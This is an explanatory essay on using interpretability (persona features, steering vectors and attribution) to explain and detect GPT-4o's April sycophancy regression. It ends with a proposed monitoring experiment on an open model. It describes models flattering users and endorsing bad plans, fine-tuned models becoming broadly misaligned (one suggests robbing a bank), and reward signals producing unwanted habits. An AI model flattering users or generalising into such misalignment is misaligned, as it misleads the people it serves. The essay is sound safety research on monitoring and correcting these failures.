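A higher score on a sycophancy direction would not show why HH endorsed bad plans, because the score could reflect a change in tone while the endorsements had some other internal cause. Even if steering HH back along the direction fixed the problem, OpenAI would still not know whether the thumbs-up reward, memory or the new data had caused it.

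### OpenAI's work on persona features

OpenAI published the closest example of an explanation at all three levels about seven weeks after the rollback, though it concerns emergent misalignment rather than sycophancy. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 wrong answers from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models misbehaved on unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

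To find out what had changed, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their average activation rose on 44 test questions, steered the original model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of these, the "toxic persona" feature, activates in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters.

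Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it made such answers less frequent. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the study, reports that steering almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but suppressed it less completely in the one trained on bad legal information.

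The team could also identify the cause in training, because they had chosen the data. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. The proposed mechanism is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, including villains, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened its tendency to imitate villains because they are more likely to give such answers.

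*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the proposed origin but does not prove that such documents created the features.

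Wang and colleagues' study also contains some of the best evidence that a persona feature can give early warning. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The team had identified the feature from models that were already misaligned, so this doesn't show that anyone would have picked it beforehand. But the feature was not hard to find, since it was still among the top 100 when they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment questions.

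The team acknowledges that a product update would be a harder case. In their experiments, they knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, and a judge could detect it easily. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the harmful change was likely to be among the largest. These measurements come from research versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any for GG or HH.

### Movement and cause

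Wang and colleagues used the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, whether or not training had moved the feature that far. Their results show that the feature can control misalignment, but not that training moved it far enough to cause misalignment. Explaining the GPT-4o update with a sycophancy direction would require evidence that the model had moved far enough along the direction. Suppose HH had drifted by 0.6. If subtracting 0.6 made its replies about as sycophantic as GG's, the drift could account for the change. If that required subtracting 6, the drift was at most a small part of the cause.

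The features that training moves most don't always have the largest effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose training moves feature A by 5 units and feature B by 0.5. Each unit of A adds 0.01 to the log-probability of a flattering reply, and each unit of B adds 0.4. A then adds 0.05 in total and B adds 0.2, so B has four times the effect of A even though it moved a tenth as far.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimate this kind of product, which they call attribution. They take several replies to the same prompt, some good and some bad, and calculate how much each feature favoured the bad ones. In their study of undesirable validation, which used 148 pairs of replies, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could change the behaviour than the top 100 by difference in activation. They expect differences in activation to be an even poorer guide after broader training, in which a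 model learns many things at once. Most updates to deployed models would involve training of this kind.

The "provocative" feature had the highest attribution in this study and in a parallel one on emergent misalignment. Steering towards it increased undesirable validation by 40% and misalignment by 53%. This is the closest OpenAI's published research comes to the April failure, but it doesn't explain how the model came to validate users.

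A model might also become sycophantic by losing a good trait. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that training on bad advice weakened several features related to a helpful assistant, and that these features help cause aligned behaviour. If HH flattered people because a feature for candour had weakened, searching only for features that had strengthened would miss part of the explanation.

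### When training acts like steering

The link between movement and behaviour would be simplest if training worked like steering, and *Where is the Mind?* argues that it sometimes can. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the new weights may add nearly the same vector b to the activations on every input. If b points along a persona direction, the result is the same as steering.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence for this in a small setting. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, they fine-tuned single layers of Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on narrow tasks, such as always choosing the risky option. They examined what the fine-tuning added to the activations at 40 tokens, half of them from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the additions lay along the same line.

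A constant addition should be easy to recognise, because it would produce nearly the same drift, b · u, on every prompt when two checkpoints read the same text. In the earlier invented example, the drift averaged 0.6 but had a standard deviation of 1.6 across prompts, so a constant vector could not explain most of the differences. The drift from the April update might have varied in a similar way, because the update combined several changes and the model probably flattered people more on some subjects than others.

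Even a constant vector may not point in the direction a researcher expects. In another task, Gemma learned what a function did from training data that referred to the function only by a meaningless codename. The vectors found by training had little similarity to the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the model's activations for the function's real name and for its codename. Repeating the training with a different random seed also produced a different vector.

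A vector can also have a large effect for a trivial reason. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train single vectors that improved models' mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added at the last layer gave more than half the improvement of training the whole model. It worked mainly by making the model start its answer with "To", and adding that word to the end of the prompt gave about three-quarters of the vector's benefit. A vector that reproduced much of HH's flattery might likewise do little more than make replies open with a compliment.

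### Why steering cannot identify the direction

Venkatesh and Kurapath proved that many different vectors can steer a model in the same way, at least when the steering is weak enough to have a roughly linear effect. This makes it especially risky to rely on steering for an explanation after the fact.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how. The vertical coordinate doesn't affect the later layers, so (2, 0) and (2, 2) pass a steering check equally well. Suppose an update moves every activation by (0, 1), which has no effect on the text. The score on (2, 0) stays the same, while the score on (2, 2) rises by about 0.7. A researcher who had extracted (2, 2) would see a clear rise along a direction that controls sycophancy. If the update had also made the model more sycophantic through some other layer, the researcher might wrongly blame this shift.

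Steering back would not reveal the mistake, because subtracting 0.7 along (2, 2) also changes the horizontal coordinate. The model would become less sycophantic even though the vertical movement had no effect. A better check is to add the whole measured shift, (0, 1), to the old checkpoint. Its replies would stay the same, which would show that the shift was not responsible.

It is less clear how much a steering vector can vary in real models without changing its effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to their steering vectors and found little change in the steered text. The average standardised difference was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and researchers usually treat differences below 0.2 as negligible. But if the steering vectors were much longer than 1, such small additions would have made little difference anyway.

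In a harder test, Sinii and colleagues trained a new vector at each of two layers, requiring it to be perpendicular to a successful one. Neither new vector performed as well as the original. This is consistent with the proof, which allows ineffective components to be added to a good vector but does not show that a perpendicular vector can replace it. Still, the result suggests that the choice of direction is less arbitrary than the proof alone might imply.

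### Which ingredient caused it

OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on several changes in combination, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one cause, the heavy weight on exchanges that users had liked. Projections could help decide between these accounts if OpenAI scored versions of the model with each change separately and in combination. The drifts below are invented.

| Version | One ingredient responsible | Effects add up | Ingredients reinforce each other |
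|---|---|---|---|
| User-feedback reward only | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Memory changes only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fresher data only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

OpenAI says it often tests individual adjustments before combining them, so it may already have had the versions in the first three rows. If so, scoring them would have required no new training. Also testing pairs of ingredients would show which ones reinforced each other. Three ingredients make eight combinations, counting the version with none, so training each combination three times would take 24 runs. That is expensive for a model of GPT-4o's size but manageable for a small one.

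The team should measure behaviour on the same versions, because behaviour can change suddenly even if the ingredients do not interact. If 1% of replies are excessively flattering and each ingredient triples the odds of flattery, one ingredient raises the rate to 2.9%, two to 8.3%, and all three to 21%. Someone who read 100 replies from each single-ingredient version would expect about three flattering ones instead of one, and could easily miss the difference. If the projection rose in proportion to the logarithm of the odds, it would increase by the same amount with each ingredient. A projection could add most to OpenAI's account by detecting small contributions that looked harmless in the replies.

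However, the responsible reward can sometimes be found without using activations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its later models kept mentioning goblins. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality option accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared training responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for sounding nerdy gave higher scores to responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The mentions also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI removed the reward.

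OpenAI could examine the April update in the same way, by checking whether the thumbs-up reward favoured the more sycophantic of two responses to a prompt. Flattery is harder to count than mentions of goblins, so a judge or a projection would have to label the responses. A projection could be useful for that even if it didn't explain how the model produced them.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

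Researchers outside OpenAI can't run these tests on GPT-4o, but they could run them on an open model such as OLMo-3-7B. They would first need to create a known regression with a similar cause. To do this, they would train one group of models on a reward for correct and honest answers, and a second group on the same reward plus one that predicts users' approval, giving the approval reward several weights. People would then compare the models' replies to confirm which models had become more sycophantic.

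The experiment would also need many harmless updates, including maths training, newer data, different formatting and a warmer tone that human raters still consider honest. If a monitor raised no alarms on 20 harmless updates, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it raised none on 60, that limit would fall to 5%.

Before training any of these models, the team would extract directions for agreement, praise and validation from the starting checkpoint, and fix the layer, the prompts and the alarm threshold. In a similar study of emergent misalignment, Nadaf extracted persona directions before any misaligned model existed and compared them with matched random directions. Nadaf argues that extracting directions beforehand distinguishes a pre-existing cause from a description of a model that has already gone wrong.

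The people running the behavioural tests and the people computing the projections should not know each other's results or how each checkpoint was trained. Otherwise, either group could adjust its prompts until the two measures agreed. The behavioural tests should cover praise, validation, pushback and actual decisions, and human raters should check a sample of the judge's scores.

To compare the direction fairly with the behavioural tests, the team would set both to the same false positive rate on the harmless updates, then count how many regressions each one caught and how early. The direction would be worth using if it caught regressions that the tests missed, or caught the same ones sooner. If scores along the direction rose just as much in the warm but honest models, it would be measuring tone rather than sycophancy.

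The team could then use the same models to test the explanation. They would add a sycophantic model's average shift to the starting checkpoint and measure how much of the sycophancy appeared. They would then remove the part of the shift that lay along the chosen direction, and compare the effect with removing equally large parts along random directions. The direction seems most likely to explain only part of the sycophancy, such as most of the extra praise but little of the validation. If OpenAI still has the weights, it could run these two steps on GG and HH themselves.
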